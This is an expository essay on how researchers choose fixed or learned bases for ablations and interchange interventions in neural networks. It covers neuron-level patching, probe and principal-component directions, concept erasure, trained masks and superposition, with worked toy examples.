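# Fixed and learned bases for causal interventions in neural networks

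## Interventions on a network's activations and why they need a basis

In a causal intervention on a neural network, a researcher runs the network on an input, overwrites some of the intermediate values it computes, lets the computation continue, and compares the output with that of an undisturbed run. Such experiments are a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts do.

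Before intervening on part of a network's state, a researcher has to decide what the parts are. The state at any one point in a modern network is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and there are infinitely many ways to divide it into parts. One way is to choose a basis, a set of directions such that every state is a weighted sum of them. Researchers who choose different bases can run what looks like the same experiment on the same network and get different answers.

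### The state of a transformer

Most of the experiments concern transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. For a given input, each layer of the model computes a new list of numbers for every token position. Each of these lists is called an activation vector.

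An activation vector starts as a fixed list of numbers that represents the token. In each layer, the attention block adds information from other positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block adds the result of processing each position separately. The vector at any depth is therefore the starting list plus the outputs of all earlier blocks. This running sum is called the residual stream. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the units on which researchers intervene, describes the stream as a passive channel that carries the blocks' results onward without doing any computing itself.

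The MLP block expands the incoming vector into a longer list of numbers, typically one and a half to four times as long, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each number separately. ReLU, for instance, replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers after this nonlinear step are the MLP neurons. The block then projects them back down to the width of the residual stream.

The survey and many other papers use "neuron" for any entry of any activation vector. It is safer to call an arbitrary entry a "standard coordinate" and keep "MLP neuron" for the hidden units of an MLP. This is because a nonlinearity acts on each MLP neuron separately, which makes these neurons a privileged basis, while nothing comparable picks out the individual entries of the residual stream.

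### Why intervene at all

An older way to study activation vectors is to train a classifier, called a probe, on them. Suppose a model has processed "The key" and must continue with "is" or "are". A researcher collects the activation vectors at the noun for many singular and plural subjects and trains a probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the vectors contain information about grammatical number.

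A model may not use the information that a probe finds in its activations. Mueller and colleagues warn that probing yields many false positives, because some directions in activation space correlate with a concept without carrying its influence to the output. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) also note in *Causal Abstraction*, a mathematical framework for experiments of this kind, that a successful probe does not guarantee that the representation plays any causal role in the model's behaviour.

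The remedy is to change the information and watch the output. Neural networks are unusually good subjects for this, unlike brains or economies, where nobody can set every variable. Geiger and colleagues point out that every variable in a network can be measured and manipulated exactly.

The researcher picks a measure of the output, such as the probability of "is" minus the probability of "are" in the example. The indirect effect of a part is this measure on the normal run minus the measure after the intervention. If "is" leads "are" by 0.6 normally and by 0.1 after the researcher overwrites a part, that part's effect is 0.5. An effect of zero means only that the part made no difference for this input and this replacement value, and the part could still matter for others.

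### Ablation

An ablation replaces part of a network's activations with a value that carries no information about the current input. The logic comes from lesion studies in neuroscience, where if damage to a brain region removes an ability, the region was probably involved in it.

The simplest replacement is zero, but zero has no special meaning inside a network. A unit may normally take some other value, and setting it to zero then puts the network in a state that never occurs in ordinary use. A drop in performance may therefore reflect the unusual state more than the loss of information. The survey considers it more principled to use the part's mean value over many inputs, drawn either from the task or from general text. A mean over task sentences removes what distinguishes one sentence from another but keeps what they all share, while one over general text also removes much of what they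 share.

An average can itself be a value that no single input produces. Resampling avoids this by taking the part's value from one randomly chosen input. The value is then a real one, at the price of bringing in whatever that other input happened to contain. (Some researchers add random noise instead, which makes the results vary from run to run.)

Ablations can pick out components that are irrelevant to the behavior being studied. In the survey's example, ablating a neuron that detects the word "dog" may lower the probability of "is" after a singular subject, though the neuron has no general role in subject-verb agreement. Ablations can also miss relevant components. When researchers intervene on one attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention block), other heads sometimes compensate, which can hide the first head's contribution. According to the analysis of Geiger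 and colleagues, even a clean ablation result can establish whether a network uses a concept but not how it does so.

### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention replaces a part's value with the value it takes on a different, deliberately chosen input. The input under study is called the base, and the other is called the source. Suppose the base is "The key" and the source is "The keys". The researcher runs the model on "The keys" and records the part's value, then runs the model on "The key", writes the recorded value into the same part, and lets the model finish. If the part carries grammatical number to the output, the model's preference should move from "is" towards "are". If it carries only the fact that the sentence is about keys, the preference should not change, because both inputs share that fact.

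When we replace an activation with its value on another input, we can predict which way the output will move, whereas with an ablation we can predict only that something will get worse. The new value is also one the network really reaches on some input. Partly for this reason, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use such replacements for all their evaluations in *MIB*, a benchmark that compares methods for locating mechanisms in language models.

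Interchange requires researchers to write pairs of inputs that differ in only one respect, and the experiment then detects only the parts of the network that are sensitive to that difference. A part that takes the same value on every input never shows an effect, however much the network depends on it.

Terminology in this area is inconsistent. "Activation patching" is the most common name for the procedure, and Geiger and colleagues propose treating it as a synonym for interchange intervention. Other authors also count zeroing activations and adding noise to them as patching. A resampling ablation is mechanically the same as an interchange intervention, with the source drawn at random. Interpreting a "patching" result therefore requires knowing where the replacement value came from.

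### What counts as a part

A researcher learns very little from replacing all of a layer's activations. If the source's residual stream replaces the base's at every position of some layer, the later layers receive no information from the base, and the output is exactly what the model gives for the source input. According to the survey, this is why whole layers rarely serve as units of explanation.

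Replacing the whole vector at a single position has the same fault on a smaller scale. If the source had been "The dogs", the swap would have copied the noun along with its number, and either could have caused a change in the output. The researcher wants to overwrite the part of the vector that holds grammatical number and keep the rest. Overwriting the first hundred entries is a well-defined operation, but it assumes that grammatical number, if the vector encodes it at all, occupies some set of entries.

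A small network from Geiger and colleagues makes it plain that this can fail. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 only if both are 1. Its hidden layer stores the two inputs in a coordinate system tilted by 20 degrees:

y₁ = 0.94 x₁ + 0.34 x₂

y₂ = −0.34 x₁ + 0.94 x₂

The output step undoes the tilt, adds the two numbers and checks whether the sum is 2.

With (1, 0) as the base and (0, 1) as the source, transferring only the second input should make the network act as though it had received (1, 1) and output 1. The hidden state is (0.94, −0.34) on the base and (0.34, 0.94) on the source. Overwriting y₂ gives (0.94, 0.94), which the output step turns back into roughly (0.56, 1.20). These sum to about 1.8, so the output is 0. Overwriting y₁ instead also gives the wrong output. Neither hidden number holds x₂ alone, because each depends on both inputs. No input to this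 network produces the state (0.94, 0.94), although both entries come from real runs. Interchange guarantees that the overwritten part takes a value the network reaches, but it doesn't guarantee that the network can reach the combined state.

If we undo the tilt first, the base becomes (1, 0) and the source becomes (0, 1). Overwriting the base's second coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1). Tilting that back gives the hidden state (1.28, 0.60), and the network produces the correct output, 1.

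Nearly every method for intervening on part of an activation vector follows the same general recipe. Let h be the activation vector on the base input, h′ the vector on the source input, F an invertible map from activation vectors to a new set of coordinates, and S the set of new coordinates to overwrite. The researcher computes F(h) and F(h′), replaces the coordinates of F(h) in S with those of F(h′), and applies F⁻¹ to get a vector that the network can continue from. An ablation instead replaces the coordinates in S with zeros or their means. Because F is invertible, mapping there and back without overwriting anything leaves h unchanged. If S contains every coordinate, the whole vector is swapped and F makes no difference, so the basis matters only for partial interventions.

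### Four choices of map

The identity map leaves the vector unchanged, so the coordinates are the neurons, or the standard coordinates of whichever vector the researcher has chosen. It needs no training and adds nothing to the network.

A researcher can also rotate the vector onto directions chosen before measuring any effect. A common choice is the principal components, which are the orthogonal directions along which the activation vectors vary most over some set of inputs. Another option is a direction found by a probe.

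The other two options involve more training. The first learns directions from the effects of intervening on them. Distributed alignment search, for example, looks for a subspace where swapping in values from another input changes the output as a proposed algorithm predicts. The second uses a sparse dictionary, usually a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct each activation vector from a few active units in a very large set. Its map back to activations is not an exact inverse, since the reconstruction always differs somewhat from the original. Both methods are learned, but distributed alignment search optimises the effect on the output, while the autoencoder optimises reconstruction and sparsity without reference to what the network does next.

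Mueller and colleagues organise their survey around the choice of units, which they call mediators because they stand between input and output in a causal chain. They want an explanation in terms of these units to involve little of the network, hold over many inputs, cover only the behaviour in question, and be faithful to the original model. No type of unit is best on all four criteria. Neurons are already part of the network and a researcher can list them all, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Directions that do not align with single neurons are often more specific and easier to interpret. But there are infinitely many of them, so finding good ones takes optimisation, which can produce a concept that was never in the model. This risk is the main argument against learned bases, and it is serious enough that a good score on the training objective should not count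 as evidence by itself.

### Which basis, and which of its coordinates

Choosing F and choosing S are separate decisions, but discussions that compare neurons with learned directions often confuse them. The survey discusses types of units separately from methods of searching among them. The experiments in *MIB* also separate the two decisions, using one step to map the vector to new coordinates and another to select some of those coordinates.

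Choosing which coordinates to intervene on is hard even in a fixed basis. Testing each coordinate alone takes one intervention per coordinate, which is feasible for a vector of moderate size. But testing every set of coordinates quickly becomes infeasible, since even twenty coordinates have more than a million non-empty subsets. Researchers therefore often rank coordinates by individual effect and keep the top few, or estimate all the effects at once from gradients, which is fast but sometimes inaccurate. They also train masks, which are sets of on-off switches, one per coordinate, until overwriting the switched-on coordinates has the desired effect.

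A neuron experiment with a trained mask thus has a fixed basis but a learned selection. It can overfit its training examples like any other trained method, and calling it "just neurons" hides that. A poor selection can also be mistaken for a poor basis. If a researcher overwrites the ten neurons with the largest individual effects and the output barely changes, the experiment doesn't show whether the information lies along directions that don't match individual neurons or in forty neurons of which the ranking caught ten. A fairer comparison keeps the selection method constant and varies the basis. Mueller and colleagues do this in the benchmark by training the same kind of mask over standard coordinates, principal components and the units of sparse autoencoders. Distributed alignment search fits this comparison less neatly because it constructs its directions for one particular variable,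 which leaves nothing to select afterwards.

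## Intervening on neurons and on directions chosen in advance

Once a researcher has settled on a fixed basis, the rest of the experiment follows a standard order.

1. Choose the site, meaning the layer, the token position and the vector (the residual stream, the MLP neurons or an attention head's output). The position often has to follow a word's role in the prompt. In a multiple-choice question, the token for the correct answer falls at a different place each time, so in *MIB* Mueller and colleagues let the site move with it.
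2. Choose the coordinates to overwrite, such as forty neurons or the first six principal components.
3. Choose the replacement value: zero, the mean, or the value from a source input.
4. Choose an output measure. A common one is the difference between the logits of two candidate answers. (Logits are the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities.) *MIB* uses this measure for some of its comparisons, with the caveat that no measure is perfect, because the choice of measure helps to define the task.
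5. Repeat the intervention on a random control of equal size: forty random neurons, or six random directions, at the same site and with the same kind of replacement.

The control with random neurons is needed because large interventions damage a network whichever neurons they change. Suppose overwriting forty chosen neurons halves the model's preference for "is" over "are". If overwriting forty random neurons does the same, the result doesn't show that the chosen neurons matter more to this preference than others do.

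### Neurons: gender bias in GPT-2

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect of every neuron in several sizes of GPT-2. Its "neurons" are the entries of each layer's output vector, which are standard coordinates, not MLP neurons. In their survey, Mueller and colleagues credit this work with popularizing causal experiments on network components.

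The behaviour under study was gender bias. In the paper's worked example, the model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and with "she" 22.4% of the time, a ratio of 0.14. When "man" replaces "nurse", the probabilities become 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

To find how much one neuron contributes to this, Vig and colleagues left "nurse" in the prompt but set that neuron, at the profession word, to the value it takes when "man" replaces "nurse". For professions that the model associates with men, they used the value from the "woman" prompt instead. They did this on 2,873 prompts, built from 17 sentence templates and 169 professions.

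In GPT-2 small, overwriting the top 4% of neurons, ranked by individual effect, matched the effect of overwriting all of them. Of these top neurons, 57% came from the word embeddings and the first hidden layer. Most of the remaining neurons added little, and many reduced the effect. The same analysis on a GPT-2 small with random weights gave a total effect of only 0.12, against 112.3 for the trained model, which shows that the bias comes from training. This control differs from the one in step 5, which would compare the selected 4% with a random 4%.

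The neurons' individual effects poorly predicted their joint effect. In GPT-2 small, the separate effects summed to 4.0, while overwriting all the neurons at once had an effect of 112.3. This second figure equals the total effect by construction, because overwriting every neuron at the profession word amounts to changing the word. In GPT-2 XL, the largest model, the two figures were 2.9 and 225.2. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons act synergistically.

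Some of the gap may arise because the measure is a ratio. If a hundred neurons each raise the ratio by 4%, their separate effects sum to 4, but together they multiply the ratio by about 50, even if each contributes to the logits independently of the others. However, Vig and colleagues repeated their analyses with other measures, including differences in normalised probabilities, and report that their results held. Either way, a neuron with almost no effect on its own may still matter as part of a group.

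Neurons at the same index in neighbouring layers often had similar effects, partly because the residual stream tends to carry an entry's value from one layer to the next. A list of important "neurons" drawn from many layers may therefore include the same information several times.

### Ablating a direction

A neuron is the simplest kind of direction, a vector with a 1 in one entry and 0 everywhere else. The same interventions work for any vector v of length 1. To mean-ablate it, the researcher computes

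h' = h − v(v·(h − mean))

where h is the activation vector and "mean" is the average activation vector over some reference set of inputs. The dot product v·(h − mean) measures how far h lies from the average along v, and the formula subtracts that much of v. Take h = (3, 1), a mean of (1, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8). The dot product is 1.2 and the result is (2.28, 0.04). Both entries have changed, but the component along v is now 1.4, exactly the mean's, and the component at right angles to v is the same as before.

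Leaving out the mean turns this into a zero ablation, and replacing the mean with the source's activation vector turns it into an interchange intervention. To ablate several directions, the researcher first makes them orthogonal to one another and then subtracts one such term for each. Otherwise, the part that overlapping directions share would be subtracted twice.

### Where the directions come from

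Principal components can be computed from a collection of activation vectors without labels, and they are ranked by how much of the collection's variance they capture. Much of this variance may be unrelated to the behaviour being studied, so the choice of vectors matters a great deal.

When the examples are labeled, the simplest choice of direction is the difference of class means. The researcher averages the activations for singular subjects, does the same for plural ones, subtracts one average from the other and scales the result to length 1. The direction also reflects anything else that differs on average between the groups, such as sentence length if the plural sentences happen to be longer.

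The weight vector of a linear probe is another candidate, but it usually points in a different direction. Suppose singular and plural subjects differ only in the first entry of the activation vector, but the same noise appears in both the first and second entries. A good probe subtracts some of the second entry from the first to cancel the noise, so its weight vector tilts away from the line along which the classes differ. Ablating the probe's direction leaves part of that difference in place, and a new probe can detect it.

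### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure is a family of methods that edit activations until no linear classifier can recover a given concept. In iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the researcher trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects its weight direction out of the activations, and repeats this with new classifiers until one does no better than guessing. Each round also removes any other information along that direction. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) calls this approach predictive erasure and contrasts it with methods that work from covariances.

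The best known covariance method is least-squares concept erasure, from *LEACE* (2023). It needs only one step because of the theorem that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation vector. The "if" direction has a short proof. For the usual convex loss functions, replacing every vector with its class mean never raises a linear classifier's average loss. If the means are equal, the classifier then receives the same input for every example, so its loss can't be lower than that of the best constant guess.

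Many edits equalise the means, and mean-ablating the difference of class means is one of them. Among all edits that consist of a linear map plus a constant, LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change to the activations:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x])

The matrix W whitens the activations, so that they vary equally in all directions and their coordinates are uncorrelated. P projects onto the whitened directions that covary with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that this operation removes at most one direction in the whitened coordinates when the concept has two classes.

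The two-class case also shows how LEACE relates to the simpler directions. If δ is the difference of class means and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations (assumed invertible), the formula becomes

r(x) = x − δ · (δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − E[x])) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

The vector Σ⁻¹δ is the weight vector of the linear discriminant, a standard linear probe. LEACE therefore uses the probe's direction to measure how much to remove, then subtracts that amount along the difference of means.

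In the noisy example, suppose both entries have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the classes differ only in the first entry. Mean ablation sets the first entry to 0, which gives a mean squared change of 1. LEACE sets it to 0.8 times the second entry, the best linear guess at its value, which gives a mean squared change of 0.36. Both edits leave the classes with equal means. LEACE's change is no longer smaller when the activations are uncorrelated, with zero mean and equal variances. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that deleting a concept's direction is then a special case of LEACE.

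The guarantee still allows the classes to differ in ways that do not affect their means, and later layers could use those differences because they are nonlinear. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that even a linear score can stay informative if we judge it by how it ranks pairs of inputs. Suppose one group always scores 0, while the other scores −1 90% of the time and 9 the rest of the time. Both groups average 0, yet a member of the first outranks a member of the second 90% of the time. *LEACE* also describes concept scrubbing, which applies the eraser at every layer in turn, and uses it to measure how much language models rely on part-of-speech information.

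### Why these bases count as fixed

All these directions come from data, and a probe's direction is learned through training. They still count as fixed because their construction doesn't depend on how the model's output responds to an intervention. If ablating a probe's direction changes the output, that is therefore independent evidence that the model uses information along that direction.

This independence is easy to lose. A researcher who tries the probe directions from thirty layers and reports the one with the largest effect has chosen that direction by its effect, so she needs fresh inputs to measure the effect fairly.

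### Counting characters

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) give a careful example of the whole procedure in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, predicts when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not a picture of the page, so it has to track how many characters have passed since the last newline.

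The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. They then averaged the residual stream after layer 2 over all tokens with the same character count, for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among these 150 averages. Averaging reduces the effect of topic, grammar and anything else that does not vary with the count, so the leading components are much more likely to describe the count than components of the raw activations would be.

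The 150 averages lie on a curve that twists through the six dimensions, so ablating one direction would presumably leave much of the curve intact. A single direction would have looked sufficient at first, because a linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect.

Gurnee and colleagues ablated the count subspace by setting the top k components to zero at one early layer, and compared the effect with that of zeroing a random k-dimensional subspace. They measured the model's loss (how badly it predicts the next token) separately for newlines and for all other tokens. Ablating the count subspace had a large effect only when the next token was a newline.

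I think the split by token type is better evidence than the random control. A random subspace of the same dimension probably contains much less of the activations' variance than the leading components do, so removing it changes the activations less. But if the count subspace mattered only because it contained a lot of variance, removing it should also have hurt the prediction of other words.

Gurnee and colleagues caution that a subspace found from a set of features may not belong to those features alone, a caveat that applies to every method in this section. Networks can store more features than they have dimensions (superposition), so other features may share the subspace, and ablating it removes them too. The researchers consider their design more justified than usual because the count subspace is active on nearly every token, which makes other features less likely to share it.

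They followed the ablation with a more precise test on one prompt, where the next word is "aluminum" but the line has no room for it. The count at the end of the prompt was 42. To make the count appear to be another value, c, they subtracted the average activation for 42 and added the average for c at the last two tokens in three adjacent early layers. Making this change only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to alter the model's line-breaking. They also ran both tests on the number of characters remaining in the line, using a two-dimensional subspace. As before, ablation had a large effect only before newlines, and swapping averages changed the newline prediction.

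### Learning which coordinates to overwrite

Unlike principal components, neurons have no natural order, and the GPT-2 results show the weakness of ranking neurons one at a time. Desiderata-based masking (DBM) instead trains a mask that selects a whole set of neurons at once.

The name comes from Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023), who applied the idea to attention heads and MLP blocks in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*. They looked for the parts of the language model LLaMA-13B that fetch the value of x in small arithmetic problems with variables x and y. A desideratum states what should happen when the right parts are overwritten. Each training example has an original prompt, an alternate prompt that supplies the replacement values, and a target output.

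They used two desiderata. If the alternate prompt has a different value of x, the output should change to the alternate prompt's answer. If the prompts differ only in whether they have a plus or a minus sign, the output should stay the same, because fetching x does not depend on the operation.

Every component gets a weight w between 0 and 1, and its activation becomes

w·v + (1 − w)·vₐ

where v is the value on the original prompt and vₐ the value on the alternate. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to their targets, and a penalty discourages overwriting many components. After training, the researchers round each weight to 0 or 1.

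The mask selected nine attention heads and one MLP out of 1,640 components. On held-out addition and subtraction problems, overwriting these ten components produced the alternate's answer 84% of the time when x changed, and preserved the original answer 82% of the time when only the operation changed. The researchers scored only the first digit. The selection also worked on multiplication, which was not included in training.

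A mask trained on only the first desideratum did better on the first test, at 93%, but fell to 11% on the second. It selected mostly late MLPs, which Davies and colleagues suspect write the finished answer. When training a mask, examples in which the output should stay the same are therefore as important as those in which it should change.

For neurons the recipe is nearly the same. In *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for separating the attributes that a model stores about an entity, each neuron has a trainable number m and takes the value

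(1 − σ(m/T)) · base + σ(m/T) · source

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the training procedure changes the temperature T gradually so that each switch ends up close to fully on or fully off. (Here 1 means "overwrite", the reverse of the convention of Davies and colleagues. *RAVEL* also expands the abbreviation DBM differently, as "differential binary masking".)

The coordinates can belong to any basis, and *MIB* compares masks over three bases. Its training targets come from a high-level causal model, a small, readable algorithm proposed to describe what the network computes. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) trains a mask over the singular vectors of the activations, which are the principal components if the activations have zero mean.

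Training selects which coordinates to intervene on but does not change their directions. This can be enough. On the easier of *MIB*'s science question sets, the best masks over standard coordinates matched the causal model's predictions for the answer token at least 99% of the time. But if the basis mixes variables together, no mask can separate them. The tilted network of Geiger and colleagues has two hidden numbers, so there are only four possible masks, and none transfers the second input alone.

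### When nothing happens

If a researcher overwrites her chosen neurons and the output does not change, the result applies only to the site, measure, inputs and replacement values she tested. It does not show that the network doesn't use the concept, or even that those neurons are not involved in any such use.

Neurons that have little effect when changed one at a time may matter only in combination with others. In GPT-2 small, the separate effects add up to less than 4% of the joint effect, so near-zero results for single neurons are very weak evidence about the group. Other components may have compensated for the change, as Mueller and colleagues report for attention heads in their survey. The replacement value may also have been too close to the original. If a feature is absent from most inputs, its mean is close to its usual value, so mean ablation changes very little on those inputs.

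The researcher may also be looking for the wrong quantity. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the counting mechanism with probes and patching alone and made little progress. They explain in hindsight that they had trained probes for quantities the model does not represent cleanly, such as a combination of the current position and the line width.

When swapping only the chosen coordinates doesn't change the output, overwriting the whole vector at the same site helps narrow down the reason. If that doesn't change the output either, the problem lies with the site, the source input, the measure or compensation elsewhere in the network, and a different basis won't fix it. If the full swap works, the site carries the information, but the chosen coordinates don't carry enough of it by themselves.

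The next step is to train a mask over all the coordinates and test it on held-out inputs. If it succeeds with a few coordinates, the original selection was poor. If the output changes only when the mask includes most of the coordinates, the information is probably spread across this basis, and other directions may represent it more compactly.

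## How a fixed basis can miss a feature

If a network stores a feature along a direction that combines many neurons, overwriting one neuron changes the feature only partly. It also changes any other features that the neuron helps to represent.

Suppose a feature lies along a direction v of length 1, and the base and source inputs differ only in this feature. Their activation vectors then differ by d·v, where d is the difference in the feature's strength. The feature's readout is the dot product of v with the activation vector. Overwriting entry i with its source value changes the readout by d·vᵢ², which is a fraction vᵢ² of the full difference d. These fractions add up to 1, so if the feature is spread evenly over a thousand entries, overwriting one of them changes the readout by only 0.1% of d.

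The same edit changes the readout of any other feature, with direction w, by d·vᵢwᵢ. When v and w are orthogonal, these changes sum to zero over the whole vector, so a full swap doesn't change the other feature's readout. Swapping only some entries breaks this cancellation. For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8) and w = (0.8, −0.6), overwriting the first entry changes the intended feature's readout by 0.36d and the other feature's by 0.48d.

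### An argument from 1986

This argument is much older than language models. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrasted local representations, which have one unit for each entity, with distributed representations, in which each entity corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in the patterns of many entities. They observed that many people assume local representations are best because they are natural and simple. A researcher who looks for "the neuron for grammatical number" makes a similar assumption.

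They also gave a reason why overlapping patterns can be useful. Suppose a network has similar patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas. When it learns that chimpanzees like onions, the change in its weights also affects its predictions about gorillas. Orthogonal patterns would prevent all interference between items, but also this kind of generalisation. Some overlap between features may therefore be part of how a network works, and a better basis will not remove it.

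They argued that a network still needs separate modules for completely different kinds of thing, so its representations are "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". A researcher may therefore be right about which layer or attention head matters but wrong to divide its output into single entries.

Smolensky connected these patterns to the choice of basis in a chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, credit him with proposing that a basis not aligned with individual neurons can reveal interpretable structure. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) called the activities of individual units "subsymbols". He wrote that what a traditional model of the mind represents with one symbol typically corresponds to a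 large number of subsymbols. On this view, a neuron can have a stable meaning that is more fine-grained than the concept a researcher wants to swap.

### The rotated AND network

Geiger and colleagues make the problem concrete with a close relative of the tilted network described earlier. It also rotates its two inputs by 20 degrees, though in the opposite direction, and its output step reads the rotated values directly:

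h₁ = 0.94 x₁ − 0.34 x₂

h₂ = 0.34 x₁ + 0.94 x₂

O = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

The network answers True when O is positive.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | O | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | False |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | False |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

The network computes AND correctly. The proposed high-level algorithm stores the first input in one variable and the second in another, then returns True if both are true. To test whether h₁ holds the first variable, we use (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source. Replacing the first variable's value with its value from the source should give the algorithm two true values, so it returns True.

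In the network, overwriting h₁ gives the hidden state (0.60, 0.94), and O is −0.26, which means False. This has the same effect on the hidden state as raising x₁ from 0 to 0.88, most of the way to 1, and also lowering x₂ from 1 to 0.68.

Undoing the rotation before the swap fixes this, as it did in the tilted network. The hidden state becomes (0.60, 1.28) and O is 0.08, which means True. The margin is narrow, but it is the same as on a normal run with (1, 1).

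Geiger and colleagues conclude that the negative result in the neuron basis was spurious, since the choice of basis was arbitrary. But the failure is easy to miss. Swapping h₁ gives the wrong answer for only one of the 16 possible pairs of base and source, the pair above. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's, is therefore 15/16, or 94%. A network that always answered False would score 75%. A researcher who tested a random sample of pairs could easily decide that h₁ holds the first input and dismiss the occasional failure as noise.

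The example proves that a fixed basis can fail, but not that it often does. It uses hand-chosen weights, and the rotation can exactly undo them because the hidden layer has no nonlinearity.

### More features than dimensions

In the AND network, the right rotation solves the problem completely because the two features lie along orthogonal directions in a two-dimensional space. When a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, some of the feature directions have to overlap, and no rotation can separate them all.

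Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training small networks to compress a list of made-up features x into a shorter vector h and then recover them:

h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. Every feature was zero with some fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. When the features were always active, the networks stored only the most important ones, as many as there were dimensions, along orthogonal directions. But when the features were rarely active, the networks stored more features than there were dimensions, along overlapping directions. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than dimensions.

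For three equally important and equally rare features in a plane, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with directions 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of these is −0.5. If only feature 2 is active, at strength 1, the three readouts are −0.5, 1 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and the network recovers the input perfectly. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the readout for each is 0.5. If all three are active at strength 1, the activation vector is zero and the information is lost. These collisions matter little when features are rarely active. If each feature is active independently on 5% of inputs, about 95% of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one.

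Zero-ablating the direction of feature 1 can weaken or strengthen feature 2, an unrelated feature, depending on the input. When only feature 2 is active, its readout falls from 1 to 0.75, even though there is no feature 1 to remove. When both features are active, feature 2's readout rises from 0.5 to 0.75, because the ablation also removes the interference from feature 1.

No choice of direction avoids this damage. Ablating a direction u of length 1 lowers the readout of a feature that is active alone by (vᵢ·u)². In the triangle, these three losses add up to 1.5 for any u. A feature loses at most 1, when it is removed completely, so the other two always lose at least 0.5 between them. If u is orthogonal to v₂, feature 2 loses nothing, but features 1 and 3 each lose 0.75. This constraint holds whether the direction is found by training or chosen in advance.

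For the same reason, no orthogonal basis gives each of the three features its own coordinate. The basis has two axes at right angles, and no two of the features are at right angles, so at most one feature can lie on an axis. A non-orthogonal basis doesn't work either. If v₁ and v₂ are the axes, then v₃ = −v₁ − v₂, so feature 3 has coordinate −1 on both. Giving each feature its own unit requires more units than dimensions, which a sparse dictionary provides.

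Superposition can occur even along a single neuron. In the toy networks, two features often formed an antipodal pair, pointing in exactly opposite directions. If such a pair lies along one coordinate, the features are perfectly aligned with the basis, but ablating that coordinate removes both.

### How much damage superposition does

The two-dimensional example probably overstates the problem for a real network. Suppose a vector with 1,000 entries stores 10,000 features in directions spread evenly through the space. Ablating any direction then causes a total loss of 10, by the same reasoning that gave 1.5 for the triangle. If the direction belongs to one of the features, that feature loses 1 and the other 9,999 lose 9 in total, or about 0.001 each. Most of those other features are also inactive on any given input.

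The impossibility result still holds here, but its practical effect on an average feature is tiny. Features that overlap more than average lose more, and the chimpanzee and gorilla example suggests that these may be features with related meanings. A researcher should therefore look first for side effects on closely related behaviour, which a test on random text could easily miss.

It is unclear how well this geometry describes large models, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. They suspect that the neat shapes are at least partly peculiar to their toy networks, and they also defined the features of those networks in advance. Nobody has a list of a language model's features, so their number and the angles between them are unknown.

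### The reply from privileged bases

According to the distributed-representation argument, a network's own coordinates are one arbitrary basis among many. This is correct for some activation vectors. Elhage and colleagues explain why using word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input. If we multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix M and the weights that read them by M⁻¹, the coordinates change but the model behaves exactly as before. We therefore can't determine from the model's behaviour which coordinates are the "real" ones.

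Much the same holds for the residual stream if M is a rotation. The attention and MLP blocks read from and write to the stream through linear maps, which can absorb the rotation. Many models also normalise the vector before a block reads it, dividing it by a multiple of its length, but rotation does not change the length. (The normalisation usually also scales each entry separately, but we can merge these scaling factors into the next block's weights before rotating.) Anyone could therefore rotate the residual stream of a finished model without changing its outputs, but a finding about entry 512 of the original stream would no longer apply to entry 512 of the rotated one.

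This trick fails for MLP neurons because a nonlinearity acts on each of them separately. Applying a ReLU to (1, −1) gives (1, 0). If we rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees first, we get (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The rotation changes the result, so the architecture distinguishes these coordinates from others, and it may also make features more likely to align with them during training.

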